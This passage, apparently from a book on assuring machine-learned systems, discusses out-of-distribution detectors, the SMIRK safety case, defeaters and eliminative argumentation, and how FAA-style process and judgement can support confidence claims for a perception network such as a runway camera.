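In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review the uses of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors in a safety case. They note that conventional assurance needs most of the safety knowledge in advance. A safety case for a learned system is valid only within its operating domain, so the developer needs a way to tell when the system has left that domain.

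They distinguish three situations in which a network can face inputs it can't handle, using a traffic-sign detector as the example. The last column gives an assessment of how well a detector that measures how much an input differs from the training data would work in each situation.

| Where the problem lies | Example | Would unlikeness reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operating domain | A Chinese sign seen by a car built for Europe | Often, unless the sign resembles a European one |
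| Inside the domain but poorly covered by the data | A rare sign that appears in few training images | Possibly |
| Inside the covered region but badly learned | A sign the network never learned because its settings favoured the overall score | Probably not, because the training data contain it |

Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to cover all three problems. A safety case has to distinguish them, because each needs a different remedy. The first might require the car to hand over to a driver or stop, the second might require more data, and the third might require a change in training. The team cannot tell from an alarm alone which remedy to use.

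Detectors can support the safety argument before and after release. During development, a detector's result can be a criterion for accepting the software. In operation, a monitor checks that the assumptions made at design time still hold and logs any violation that would invalidate the safety case. The developer also needs a plan for immediate action and later correction when the monitor raises an alert, and so has to maintain the safety case for as long as the system is in use.

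A period without alerts is weak evidence that the assumptions still hold, because a detector with a low c_unlisted would also raise no alerts while conditions changed.

The published safety case for SMIRK, a demonstration emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, shows how narrow the evidence for a detector can be. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues released the safety case with the software. SMIRK uses a network to recognise pedestrians and an autoencoder as the OOD detector. The detector's main purpose is to prevent braking for things that are not pedestrians, so the system does not brake if the detector rejects an input.

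The team tested the detector on simple geometric shapes in the simulator, within a deliberately small operating domain. The tests therefore support a claim about rejecting such shapes, not about rejecting unfamiliar objects in general. A false alarm, in which the detector rejects a real pedestrian, would also suppress the braking. SMIRK was meant to provide an argument that outsiders can inspect in full, and it is a good example of one, but its detector's c_listed value applies only to a very short list.

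### Writing the gap into the case

A safety case can state that its list may be incomplete. Bloomfield and colleagues do this with defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. Their examples of doubts include untreated hazards, personal bias and insufficient test coverage. They also suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim.

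Suppose the runway team claims that its monitor catches at least 85% of wrong positions, based on a sample in which it caught 180 of 200. A reviewer might record these doubts:

| Doubt | Possible answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight in the sample used one airport in summer | Collect more flights, or limit the claim to that airport and season | Conditions too rare for the sample to contain |
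| The reference position came from the same airport database as the camera's | Survey the runway separately | Any other source that both share |
| The team has retrained the network since the test | Repeat the test on recordings kept out of training | Conditions that arose after the recordings |
| The team may have overlooked a hazard | Independent review and reports from service | Hazards that reviewers and crews also overlook |

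The team can check the answers to the first three doubts but can never fully resolve the fourth. Bloomfield and colleagues include a hazard analysis template whose claim is that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios. Its inputs include an appropriate process and suitably qualified and experienced people. The FAA accepts the same kind of support for a functional hazard assessment.

Doubts can also reduce the stated confidence. If a statistical test supports the 85% with 95% confidence, and the reviewer sees a 10% chance that the test's assumptions are wrong, then the confidence in the claim is at least

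1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85.

The 10% figure is a judgement, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider such calculations still a research topic. They expect that in many cases assessors will work on the doubts until none seems significant, then call the confidence "adequate". Their approach is part of a method called Assurance 2.0.

Eliminative argumentation, a related method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, bases confidence on how many of the identified doubts the team has eliminated, so eliminating nine out of ten gives more confidence than eliminating five. The count includes only doubts that somebody raised, and a careless team could eliminate all of its doubts by raising few. The method works best when the people raising doubts have no stake in the answer, and Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops with outside experts from the United States and Germany to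 look for defeaters in their templates.

### Process in place of evidence

It is fair to object that all this replaces evidence with process. A qualified team can follow a recognised method, answer every recorded doubt and still miss the condition that causes an accident. More paperwork does not answer the objection, because a record of the team's work does not establish how often the network is wrong.

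Defenders can reply that classical practice does the same. The FAA relies on judgement to decide whether the set of failure conditions is complete and on process to limit development errors, and airliners built this way have an acceptable safety record. Defenders can therefore argue that it would be inconsistent to demand proof of completeness for a neural network when nobody has it for an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU).

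The reply justifies accepting process as part of the argument, but for a perception network, process has to support most of the claim. For an ADIRU, it covers only what a large body of counted hardware failures leaves out. The methods used for ADIRUs also have decades of results behind them, while those for perception networks are too new to have a comparable record.

The FAA has a provision for new systems that lack the data to validate an analysis. The manufacturer builds extra caution into the analysis or the design, collects data in service, and may later use the data to relax that caution, for instance by lengthening the interval between checks. The crew could at first use the runway camera's position estimate only when it agreed closely with satellite navigation, and every disagreement would be recorded for the team to explain.
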